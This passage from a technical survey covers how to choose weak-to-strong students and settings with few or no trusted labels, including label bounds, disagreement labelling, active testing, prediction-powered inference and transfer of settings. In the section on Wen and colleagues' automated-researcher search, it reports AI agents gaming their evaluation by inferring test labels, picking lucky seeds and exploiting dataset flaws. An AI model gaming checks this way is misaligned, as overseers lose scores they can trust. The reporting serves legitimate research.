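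Ranking the remaining students is harder. ATC has the best evidence among the confidence scores, but it requires true labels from similar data, and each student's confidence must have the same relation to accuracy on both datasets. Garg and colleagues tested how well ATC estimated a model's accuracy as the data changed, but not whether it ranked several students correctly on one task. An average error of 1 to 3 points could easily reverse the order of two close candidates, unless the errors were similar for both. Average confidence, CCS loss and self-agreement are less reliable, because a student that has learned its supervisor's errors can score as well as an accurate one, or better.

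## How many trusted labels does a good choice need?

A trusted set could help a user rank the students that pass the label-free checks, but by the standard calculation the user would need thousands of verified labels. A few dozen are sometimes enough if the user only needs to know which student is better, not how accurate it is.

### A bound for any set of candidates

Suppose a user scores K candidates on n random questions with true labels. By the Hoeffding bound that Oliver and colleagues used, one candidate's measured accuracy is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), so the chance that this happens to any of the K candidates is at most K times as large. If every measurement is within r/2 of the truth, the top scorer is at most r worse than the best candidate, because at most r/2 of luck favoured one and r/2 of bad luck hurt the other. Setting ε to r/2 and the total failure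 probability to d gives

n ≥ 2 · ln(2K/d) / r²

For 20 candidates, about 5,350 labels are enough to keep regret to at most 5 points with 95% probability. With 200 candidates, the number rises only to about 7,200, but limiting regret to 1 point with 20 candidates raises it to about 134,000. Even the 5-point guarantee is weak when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, since it allows a loss of 0.5 in PGR.

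The bound is this large because it holds for any set of candidates. It doesn't use the fact that students trained on the same weak labels give the same answer to most questions.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Take two students, D and E, that disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions. D is right on 7% of all questions where they disagree and E on the other 3%, so D is 4 points more accurate. On each question, D's score minus E's is 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. D's lead equals two standard errors when

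0.04 = 2 · √(0.0984 / n)

which gives n = 246. If the user had tested the students on separate sets of questions, and their accuracies were 82% and 78%, each set would have needed about 800.

Most of the 246 questions don't need labels. When both students give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a label wouldn't help choose between them. The user can run both students on all the questions unlabelled, then ask an expert to label only the 25 or so on which they disagree. With 25 disputed questions, the better student gets most of them right about 98% of the time.

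In general, the number of disputed questions to label is about (2 × share disputed / difference in accuracy)²:

| Share of questions disputed | 4-point difference | 2-point difference | 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 25 | 100 |
| 10% | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

Without labels, a user can measure the share of examples on which two students disagree, but they can't know the difference in accuracy beforehand. They can choose the number of labels based on the smallest difference they care about, because picking the worse of two closer students loses less accuracy than that.

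With 20 candidates, the best one has to beat 19 others. If each of the others is 4 points less accurate and disagrees with the best one on 10% of questions, testing on about 480 random questions keeps the total chance of a wrong choice near 5%. Only the questions on which the candidates give different answers need labels.

This also helps explain why Perez and colleagues found 32 labels useless for choosing ADAPET's settings. They didn't select questions on which the candidates disagreed. If two candidates disagree on 10% of questions, a random set of 32 contains about three that distinguish them.

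### Choosing questions when there are many candidates

Which disputed questions should an expert settle first? Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, propose a method called CODA that chooses them one at a time:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions into a consensus answer for each question, and use it to make a first guess at how often each candidate confuses each pair of classes.
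2. From these guesses, calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
3. For each unlabelled question, calculate how much its label should reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, and ask for the most informative label.
4. Update the guesses and repeat.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with between 9 and 240 candidates each. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a candidate within 1 point of the best, and more than 80% of the time it needed fewer than 100. Over the first 100 labels, it had the lowest total regret on 18 of the 26 tasks.

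But it did far worse than random labelling on two tasks with two unbalanced classes. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, its total regret was 6.1 times as high, and at one point it chose a model that gave the same answer to everything. On CivilComments, which tests the detection of toxic comments, its total regret was 2.3 times as high. The simpler rule of labelling the questions with the most disagreement worked best on both tasks, but it was unreliable elsewhere. On one image task, its regret was nearly four times that of random labelling.

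Students of a single supervisor would probably be a difficult case for CODA, because their consensus includes the errors they all copied. The method would start by favouring the students that copied the supervisor most closely. New labels would correct this slowly. With the published settings, 100 labels add a total weight of 1 to a candidate's record, while the initial guess has a weight of at least 4 for each class. Labelling a random sample of the disputed questions is less efficient but doesn't depend on the consensus being right.

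### Active testing

A user may also want to know how accurate the chosen student is, for instance to decide whether to use it at all. Questions chosen because they look difficult give too low an estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, correct for this by giving each labelled question a weight. From a pool of N questions, the user labels M, and at step m picks question i with probability q(i). The estimated error is

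(1/M) · Σ vₘ · (error on the question picked at step m)

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q(i)) − 1)

If every remaining question is equally likely to be picked, q(i) is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, a question twice as likely to be picked as under random sampling has a weight of about one half. The weights make the estimate correct on average for any set of probabilities that gives every question the student might get wrong some chance of being picked.

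The best probability of choosing an example to label is proportional to the model's error on it, which is unknown before labelling. Kossen and colleagues therefore use a second model, the surrogate, to predict how likely the tested model is to be wrong. With groups of similar networks as surrogates, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random labelling to reach the same precision on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

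The savings from active testing depend on the surrogate making different mistakes than the model being tested. When an ordinary network trained on only 250 images served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than labelling images at random. The network was confident about some of its mistakes, so those images had little chance of being picked.

The supervisor, or another student trained on its labels, would be a poor surrogate for the same reason. It would rate a copied mistake as unlikely to be an error, so that question would rarely be picked. If the question is a tenth as likely to be picked as under random sampling, it counts about ten times as much when it is picked, which makes the estimate vary widely from one attempt to the next.

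To choose between two students, the user needs to estimate the difference in their errors. Questions on which the students agree add nothing to that difference, so the user can set their sampling probability to zero and again label only questions on which the students disagree.

### Prediction-powered inference

Weak labels are nearly free, so it seems wasteful to ignore them when estimating accuracy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many unreliable predictions with a few true values. To estimate an average, they calculate

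estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The first term is the average prediction over N unlabelled examples. The second is the average error of the predictions on n labelled ones, which corrects the first. A 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

1.96 · √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

When N is large, the width depends mainly on how much the prediction errors vary, whereas with labels alone it depends on how much the true values vary.

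Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number of labels needed to reach a scientific conclusion at the 95% level in six applications, including these four:

| Question | With predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are certain protein modifications more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Has part of the Amazon been deforested? | 21 | 35 |
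| Is median gene expression above a given level? | 764 | 900 |

To apply this to a student, let y be 1 when the student is correct and f be 1 when it matches the weak label. Suppose Student A from the section on weak-label validation matches the weak label on 84.5% of 20,000 questions. On 200 trusted questions, it matches the weak label 84% of the time and the true label 78% of the time. The estimated accuracy is 84.5 − (84 − 78) = 78.5%.

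That estimate, which also uses the weak labels, is right on average but less precise than one from the trusted labels alone. For Student A, whose supervisor is right 70% of the time, the standard error from 200 trusted labels is about 3.8 points with the weak labels and 2.9 without them.

On yes-or-no questions, the basic method makes the estimate worse whenever the student is more accurate than its supervisor and both are right more than half the time. The difference f − y is nonzero on exactly the questions the supervisor gets wrong, so if the supervisor's accuracy is a, the variance of that difference is at least a(1 − a). The variance of y is s(1 − s), where s is the student's accuracy, and this is smaller than a(1 − a) when s is above a and both are above one half.

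*PPI++* (2023) notes that poor predictions can make the original intervals wider than those from labels alone, and introduces a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. One way to adapt is to multiply the predictions by a weight that can shrink to zero if they don't help. Even the best possible weight would save only about 1% of the trusted labels for Student B and practically none for Student A, because matching a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time is weak evidence that either student is right.

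The predictions help compare two students only if the supervisor is right on more than about three quarters of the questions where the students disagree. A wrong weak label on such a question reverses which student appears correct, so it shifts the difference between their scores by 2 instead of 1. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time overall may well be right less often on these questions.

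The trusted labels could be used to train a better predictor. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same small labelled set to train a predictor and to correct its errors, and reports consistently more precise results than splitting the labels between the two tasks. Li and Cai cite two later extensions: a 2024 method by Chatzi and colleagues for ranking language models, and a 2026 method by Cowen-Breen and colleagues that combines several predictors. In weak-to-strong training, combining predictors would help most if they didn't all learn from the same supervisor.

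### How the cost grows with the number of supervisors

Li and Cai, who showed that unlabelled data can't settle how much to trust each of several supervisors, also calculate how many true labels would settle it. They study numerical answers and squared error. For two students whose outputs are s₁ and s₂, the difference in error is

error₁ − error₂ = mean(s₁²) − mean(s₂²) − 2 · mean(y · (s₁ − s₂))

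We can calculate the first two terms from unlabelled questions alone. Only the last term depends on the true answer y, and questions where the two outputs are equal add nothing to it, like the undisputed questions above.

With m supervisors there are m students, one for each set of weak labels, and at most m − 1 independent differences between them. These are the directions in which the user needs to know something about the truth. Li and Cai prove that, with n true labels, a suitable method of weighting the supervisors has

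expected regret ≤ v · d / n

Here v is an upper bound on the average squared size of the true labels at any input, and d, which is never more than m − 1, measures how many directions remain unresolved. With v = 1, five supervisors and 200 labels, the expected regret is at most 4/200 = 0.02 in squared error. The formula doesn't include the number of features in the student's representation, so a larger student wouldn't need more labels for this choice.

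If the user knows exactly how each supervisor turned the truth into labels, that knowledge resolves some directions in advance, and v measures only what remains unexplained. Nobody has such a description for language models or people, so d would usually be close to m − 1.

They also prove a worst-case lower bound that grows at the same rate, although with a much smaller constant. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the regret multiplied by n and divided by the noise variance was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65, so regret grew roughly in proportion to d. A separate simulation supports the idea that bounds covering every possibility require more labels than necessary. The standard bound required 1.5 to 4 times as many labels as were actually needed to decide which of several mixtures of weak labels would produce a student better than the mixture itself.

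The theorem holds only for linear learners, such as a linear layer trained on a frozen model's features, and only if the settings are the same for every set of weak labels. It doesn't cover finetuning a whole network or retuning the learning rate for each supervisor. It therefore applies to choosing how to weight supervisors, but not to choosing most of the hyperparameters and checkpoints in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

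### Would the labels be better spent on training?

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weaker Than You Think* that validation is often the wrong use for true labels. They tested five methods of learning from weak labels on eight English datasets, where simple rules such as keyword matches supply those labels. All the tests used one pretrained model, RoBERTa-base.

The first experiment compared three ways of choosing the settings: with true validation labels, with weak validation labels, and at random. With true labels, every method did better than the weak labels it learned from. With weak labels, no method beat them by much, and the chosen models were no better than those with random settings. This is direct evidence that weak-label validation can fail completely when the labels come from rules.

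Few true labels were enough for validation. The benefit usually levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for tasks that involve finding names in text. But then Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on the validation examples, using fixed settings and no weak labels at all. They compared the result with COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, which used the same examples to choose its settings:

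| Task | True labels at which direct training caught up |
|---|---|
| Classifying texts | About 10 per class on three of four datasets |
| Identifying relations | 10–20 per class |
| Finding names, CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences or fewer |
| Finding names, OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

COSINE was better with fewer than five examples per class. At 10 per class, a two-class task needs just 20 true labels, so validation would be the better use of them only in a very narrow range.

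They also finetuned a model on weak labels, used the true labels to choose its settings, and then continued training on those same true labels. This simple approach matched or beat the more elaborate methods. With 50 true labels per class, or 500 sentences, the weak-label stage added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

The benchmark *Stronger Than You Think* disputes how widely this result applies. It reports that on tasks with more classes and more specialised subjects, models trained on true labels often needed over 1,000 examples to match weak supervision. Zhu and colleagues also note that most of their weak labels came from simple rules, and that direct training may work less well where no strong pretrained model exists.

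A stronger student has a better starting point whichever way the true labels are used. More pretraining makes a few true labels more useful, because the model already knows most of the task, and it does the same for weak labels. In the same experiments, a model pretrained on a small amount of text fitted the weak labels' errors sooner than it fitted the correct answers, while one pretrained on far more text at first agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak ones.

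Results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that either use may have little left to gain on familiar tasks. On multiple-choice questions, their 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before any training. Finetuning raised this to 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels from a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy, and to 87.0% with true labels. The best settings could hardly have added more than about a point. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 19.6% with unfiltered weak labels and 22.9% with true ones, a proportionally larger difference.

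A third use of trusted labels is to learn which weak labels to trust. In the mathematics experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter brought the student to 22.0%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to identify what the student already knows. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method raised accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% with plain finetuning to 83.3%. Both methods used true labels from other datasets, so the results don't show whether 100 trusted labels from the task itself are best used for a filter, for training or for validation.

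A user can compare these options by splitting the trusted set. They can train one more candidate, or a filter, on one part, and use the disputed questions in the rest to decide whether the new candidate is better.

### When people can label only the easy questions

These calculations assume that the trusted labels come from a random sample of the questions that matter. In weak-to-strong training, people may be able to verify only the easier ones. A large trusted set then measures accuracy precisely, but only on the easier questions.

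Suppose people can check 40% of the questions:

| | Accuracy on checkable questions | Accuracy on the others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student F | 96% | 60% | 74.4% |
| Student G | 94% | 75% | 82.6% |

Choosing by the trusted set selects F, with a regret of 8.2 points. If a share e of the questions are easy, the student that does best on them can fall short of the best overall accuracy by up to (1 − e) times the largest accuracy gap between students on the hard ones. That is at most 10 points when e = 0.9, but it could be 60 when e = 0.4.

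This is likely to happen when some students imitate their supervisor more than others. A human supervisor makes few mistakes on questions that people can check, so a student can copy all of those mistakes without losing much accuracy on such questions. If the supervisor is right on every checkable question, the trusted labels are identical to the weak labels there, and validating on the trusted set is the same as validating on weak labels.

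Training on labels for only easy examples has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of true labels that matched the weak labels. Further training on the true labels helped most when about half of them matched, and results fell substantially when more than 70% did. The true labels that contradict the weak supervisor correct its errors, and a set of only easy examples has few of them.

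Li and Cai analyse a milder problem, in which a random sample misses a rare kind of question by chance. If that kind makes up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 labels will miss it about 37% of the time, but a sample of 500 will miss it only 0.7% of the time. If nobody can label that kind of question, it will be missing no matter how many labels the user collects.

Easy questions aren't always misleading. Kay and colleagues note that accuracy on familiar data is closely related to accuracy on unfamiliar data on some benchmarks, but unrelated or inversely related on others. They conclude that data from a different source can't in general support reliable selection. Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a favourable case, a mathematics filter that they trained on an easier benchmark than the one where they used it. Even so, about 31% of the labels it kept for the harder problems were wrong, compared with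 5% for the easier ones. They used the filter to choose weak labels rather than students, so their experiment doesn't directly test choosing a student on easy questions.

Labelling only disagreements is a partial solution, because it justifies spending far more effort on each label. A team that could never verify 5,000 difficult answers might spend days on each of 25. But the team can't discard the disputed questions it fails to settle. Suppose D wins 12 of the 25, E wins 3, and nobody can decide the other 10. D has four times as many wins on the settled questions, but if E is right on all 10 of the others, E wins by 13 to 12.

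## Do settings tuned on labelled tasks carry over to a task without labels?

People who can't verify any answers on the task they care about may still have true labels for other tasks. They can tune on those tasks and reuse the result:

1. Collect several tasks with true labels, and train weakly supervised students on each one with every combination of settings under consideration.
2. Pick the combination that gives the most accurate students on average.
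3. Freeze everything, including the learning rate, the loss, the stopping rule and any thresholds.
4. Train one student on the new task's weak labels with the frozen settings, and use it.

Settings tuned on labelled tasks carry over only if the candidate settings rank in roughly the same order on the new task as on the labelled ones. The new task can be much harder, as long as the added difficulty lowers every setting's score by a similar amount.

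### Leaving out one task at a time

A user can test the assumption on the labelled tasks by pretending that one of them has no labels, choosing settings on the rest, and then looking up the regret on the task left out. In this invented example, the choice is between three weights for the confidence loss:

| Task left out | Accuracy, weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight chosen on the other three tasks | Selection regret |
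|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 84% | 87% | 88% | 0.5 | 1 point |
| Science | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.5 | 1 point |
| Ethics | 70% | 73% | 75% | 0.5 | 2 points |
| Paraphrases | 72% | 70% | 65% | 0.75 | 7 points |

Tuning the weight on other tasks gave an average regret of 2.75 points, compared with 2.25 for picking a weight at random. Tuning beat a random choice on three of the four tasks, but its regret on the fourth was high enough to make it worse on average. If the supervisor on paraphrases is right 68% of the time, the student chosen for that task is also less accurate than its supervisor.

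To see where the regret comes from, split each accuracy into three parts:

accuracy(setting, task) = difficulty(task) + average quality(setting) + interaction(setting, task)

Average quality is what the labelled tasks measure, and the interaction is how much better or worse a setting does on the new task than that average would predict. Let c be the chosen setting and b the one that is really best on the new task. The difficulty cancels, leaving

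regret = [quality(b) − quality(c)] + [interaction(b) − interaction(c)]

The first bracket can't be positive because the user chose c for its high average quality, so all the regret comes from interactions. A weight of 0.75 beat a weight of 0 by 4.7 points on the other tasks, but interactions made it lose by 7 points on paraphrases.

Measuring interactions between settings and tasks takes many tasks, and extra questions on the same tasks don't help. If one task in five reverses the ranking of two settings, a set of eight tasks will contain no reversal about 17% of the time, however many questions each task has. If a setting wins on all eight, a user can be 95% confident only that it would lose on no more than about 31% of similar tasks. If it wins on all of 22 tasks, that limit falls to about 13%.

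Both figures assume that the new task comes from the same population as the labelled ones. In the image experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, plain training scored 5.1 points lower with settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time than with oracle selection, even though the domains shared one set of classes.

### What Burns and colleagues held back

Burns and colleagues used a form of this protocol for their language tasks. They tuned on eight datasets and smaller models, then applied the settings to the other 14 datasets and to GPT-4. Every language model trained for two epochs with 32 examples per update. They fixed the rule of stopping by held-out weak labels rather than the exact step at which to stop, so each new dataset could have its own stopping point without true labels.

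They report holding out 14 datasets from hyperparameter tuning but only "about half" of the tasks throughout the project. Both statements can be true if they looked at true scores on a few of those 14 datasets while developing the methods, without tuning on them. In that case, about 11 datasets cleanly test the whole method, and a few more test only its hyperparameters.

This design guards against overfitting to the tuning datasets, but it tests transfer only to similar tasks. All 22 datasets are public benchmarks in the same yes-or-no format, with classes balanced using true labels. All the supervisors in the main experiments are small models from one family. When the researchers replaced those supervisors' errors with equally frequent errors of other kinds, the results varied widely. A human supervisor would make another kind of error, one absent from the tuning tasks.

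Sometimes the method itself does not carry over to the new task. For instance, the balancing mechanism in the confidence loss is practical only when the task has few possible answers, so it would not work on chess moves.

Tasks with labels are also a biased sample, since people label what they can judge. A chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how this could mislead a user. They finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with a maximum difficulty rating between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. The finetuned models generally beat the same models without finetuning on the full test set, but did about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. The experiment transferred trained models, rather than settings, from easy puzzles to hard ones. But a user who was deciding whether to finetune, and could check only the easier puzzles,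 would have chosen to finetune and gained nothing on the hard ones.

### A search with unlimited scores

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a much more intensive search on one labelled task, followed by tests on others. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel as automated researchers. Each had its own workspace, and all shared a forum for findings and a store of code. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that each training run took under two hours.

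The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers without supervision, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

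Giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

Several of the agents' methods use only weak labels and unlabelled data once somebody has fixed their settings. One that scored 0.93 tries random changes to the student's weights, then moves the weights in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places. It then combines 16 students trained with different seeds, so a user wouldn't have to pick a seed. Another that scored 0.68 trains for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then three epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate.

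The agents could test any choice of numbers in these recipes against true labels through the PGR server. On an unlabelled task, a user would have no basis for starting with half of the examples instead of a quarter. The 0.97 therefore came from a search guided by true labels, even for a method that never reads them during training.

The agents also exploited flaws in the data, in addition to inferring test labels and picking lucky seeds as described earlier. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

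Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions stopped the cheating only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still cheated in the same ways.

Testing on shifted data did not expose the shortcuts either. Each task's test set included some different or harder questions, but high-scoring methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also worked on those questions. A user who treats success on harder questions as proof of transfer could be misled in the same way if both sets of questions were built with the same flaw.

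### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences because the mathematics and code datasets were easier to exploit. They then used those two datasets to test whether two of the agents' methods transferred. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned baseline's PGR on code. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any finetuning, which were much less accurate on code.

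A user without labels on the new task might have predicted that failure by considering what the method depends on, but they couldn't have confirmed it, because measuring the student's initial accuracy on code requires true labels.

These experiments test methods and provide less evidence about settings. Wen and colleagues kept the methods' components fixed but allowed new hyperparameters on mathematics and code, and they don't state which labels guided that tuning. If they used the true labels, the scores show what the methods can do when tuned with an oracle on each task. Reporting scores for the same two methods with their chat settings unchanged would have tested whether settings can be frozen and reused, and the difference between the two sets of scores would have been the regret.

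The last test moved a method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, below the best. It works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses.
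2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question, from signs such as its confidence and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the strong model's opinion with the weak label by Bayes' rule, to get a probability that each response is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of such questions, the chance that A is better becomes

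(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

so the method overrules the weak label. If the supervisor is right on 90% of them, the figure is 31% and the weak label stands. And if the strong model has no opinion, so that A starts at 50%, the method will side with any supervisor that does better than chance.

Claude Sonnet 4's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, and the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. This was one trial of one idea, so it doesn't show that the agents' methods fail on large models in general, but it shows that a method with a PGR of 0.78 on one pair of models can gain almost nothing elsewhere if the signal it relies on is missing, whatever the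 hyperparameters.

### One tuning task or several

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tests more cleanly how the number of tuning tasks affects transfer. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The study used no weak supervisor, but the agents again tuned against scores that a user might not have on a new task.

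One team tuned its method on a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. On that benchmark, the method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

The researchers repeated the test with jailbreaks. Three teams, each with eight agents, tuned on different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

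In the main experiments, agents tuned on three to five benchmarks at once, and the top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The prompt-injection method above would average about 20% across its three benchmarks but have a geometric mean of zero. The equivalent in weak-to-strong tuning would be to reject any setting that leaves the student no better than its supervisor on even one labelled task. In the invented table, that rule would have rejected a weight of 0.75 if paraphrases were among the labelled tasks, but it couldn't have helped if paraphrases were the new task.

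Chen and colleagues also checked how far down the leaderboard the benefits of tuning extend. For two of the behaviours, they took methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran each through 100 simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. Methods in the middle showed almost as much benefit as those at the top. Tuning on labelled tasks may therefore help avoid bad settings but do little to help choose among good ones.

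There is direct evidence from preference data that the ranking of weak-to-strong methods can change from one dataset to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained students on one dataset of preferred chatbot responses and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, a method called SEAM produced a student that was 15.67 points less accurate than its supervisor on that dataset, but 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate on two other helpfulness datasets. Anyone choosing methods on HelpSteer3 alone would have rejected SEAM.

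Le and colleagues' own method, which limits how far the student's internal representations move from the pretrained ones, was the best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one Qwen student trained with this method was 0.33 points better than its supervisor on HelpSteer3, 4.69 points better on a second dataset and 2.61 points worse on a third. Such reversals are a reason for caution about choosing methods on a single dataset. They don't measure the freezing protocol's regret, because Le and colleagues tested finished students on new data, whereas the protocol trains a new student on the new task's weak labels, which might remove some of the reversals.

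### From small models to large ones

Tuning a large model directly is expensive, so researchers often tune a small one and adjust the result. For the learning rate, a short calculation suggests how. Take one unit in a network, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. For a given example, these changes mostly push the output in the same direction, so the output changes by about the learning rate times the network's width. Keeping that change the same in a network four times as wide therefore means dividing the learning rate by four, for example from 0.0004 at a width of 1,000 to 0.0001 at a width of 4,000. The best-known set of rules of this kind, maximal update parametrization, also adjusts the starting weights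 and applies to networks trained from scratch. Finetuning starts from pretrained weights, so the calculation is only a guide there.

Even a perfect rule for the learning rate wouldn't determine when to stop training. The rule would keep the steps comparable, but students much larger than their supervisors tend to peak earlier. A user who tuned the number of steps on a small student would therefore train a large one for too long.

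The best method can also change with model size. Someone who tuned only on small students and kept the winning method would have rejected the confidence loss, which helps mainly when the gap between the weak supervisor and the student is large. Burns and colleagues avoided this by testing a range of model sizes below GPT-4 and giving the loss a larger weight for the largest students, in effect carrying over a trend across sizes rather than a single value.

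Prompting shows a similar reversal. Instead of finetuning the student, Burns and colleagues put five examples with weak labels in its prompt. This method has very few settings, since there is no learning rate or stopping point, only a prompt to write and examples to choose. Across seven language tasks, it worked poorly for most students, but for the largest it matched or beat plain finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss was still better. Wen and colleagues found that, among their agents' ideas, those that relied on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed with small models, but they think these ideas might work with more capable ones.

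Results from quick experiments on other kinds of training also carry over unevenly. Burns and colleagues first found encouraging results for both the confidence loss and bootstrapping on linear probes, which are much faster to train than whole models. Only the confidence loss then brought large gains on language tasks with full finetuning. Two simpler losses that reward confidence had also helped the probes, but they generally did worse than the main confidence loss in finetuning. Even in an image experiment with one supervisor and one dataset, the researchers used different training lengths for probes on two students, 20 epochs for one and 5 for the other.

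Extrapolating a trend is safer than copying one value, but it needs results from several model sizes and a reason to think the trend will continue. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess, so a user who applied the language trend to chess would have wrongly expected recovery to increase with student size.

Chen and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence on size. Their agents' methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had tuned on, some of them from a different family. They compared each larger model with itself before training, so the result shows that the methods still helped, but not how much better they would have worked with settings tuned for the larger model. Anthropic notes that nobody has tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The increase in size was also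 modest. The models in the experiments of Burns and colleagues span a factor of about ten million in training compute, and the best settings changed most across the widest gaps.

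## Can any rule without true labels tell a truth-tracking student from an imitator?

Settings from labelled tasks carry over only if the new task resembles the old ones, and every label-free score has needed some assumption too. Assumptions are needed because any rule that doesn't use true labels does no better than a coin flip in at least one possible situation.

### Two worlds with the same data

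Take 100 yes-or-no questions and two students. The imitator gives the supervisor's answer to all of them. The dissenter gives the opposite answer to 20 and agrees with the supervisor on the rest. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in which answers are true:

| Questions | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on which the dissenter disagrees | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
| 20 on which all three agree | All wrong | All right |
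| 50 on which all three agree | All right | All right |
| 10 on which all three agree | All wrong | All wrong |
| **Accuracy of supervisor and imitator** | 70% | 70% |
| **Accuracy of dissenter** | 50% | 90% |

The user can see the questions, the weak labels, both students' answers and confidence, their internal activations and their whole training history. All of this is the same in both worlds, because nobody used the true answers to these questions. A deterministic rule that uses only this information must therefore choose the same student in both worlds, and in one of them its selection regret is 20 points. Flipping a fair coin limits the expected regret to 10 points in each world, and no rule can do better in both. Knowing that the supervisor is right 70% of the time doesn't help, and neither would more unlabelled questions of the same kinds.

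The argument requires both worlds to be possible. If the students disagree about whether 221 is prime, and one of them offers the factorisation 13 × 17, the user can multiply and rule out one world, but the user then has a true label.

Some rules can still work better than others in practice. If World 2 is more common among real tasks, a rule that favours dissent will usually be right. A user who thinks there is an 80% chance of being in World 2 expects a regret of 4 points from choosing the dissenter and 16 from the imitator. The user needs outside knowledge to justify the 80%, such as results on labelled tasks or a theory of how supervisors make mistakes. The two-direction model of stopping depends on the same kind of knowledge.

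### An exact example with two supervisors

Li and Cai prove a version of this argument for numerical answers. Let u, z and v be three independent quantities, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The mean square of any weighted sum of them is the sum of the squared weights, so errors are easy to calculate. The two supervisors' outputs are

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student is a linear model that can use u and z but not v. Trained on either supervisor's labels, it learns everything except v, which gives s₁ = 2u + z and s₂ = −2u + z.

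The true answer f is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. In the first world, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, a mean squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, an error of 4.25. The student does worse because the part it couldn't learn was true. In the second world, the same part is wrong, and leaving it out helps:

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −(u/2 + v) |
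|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
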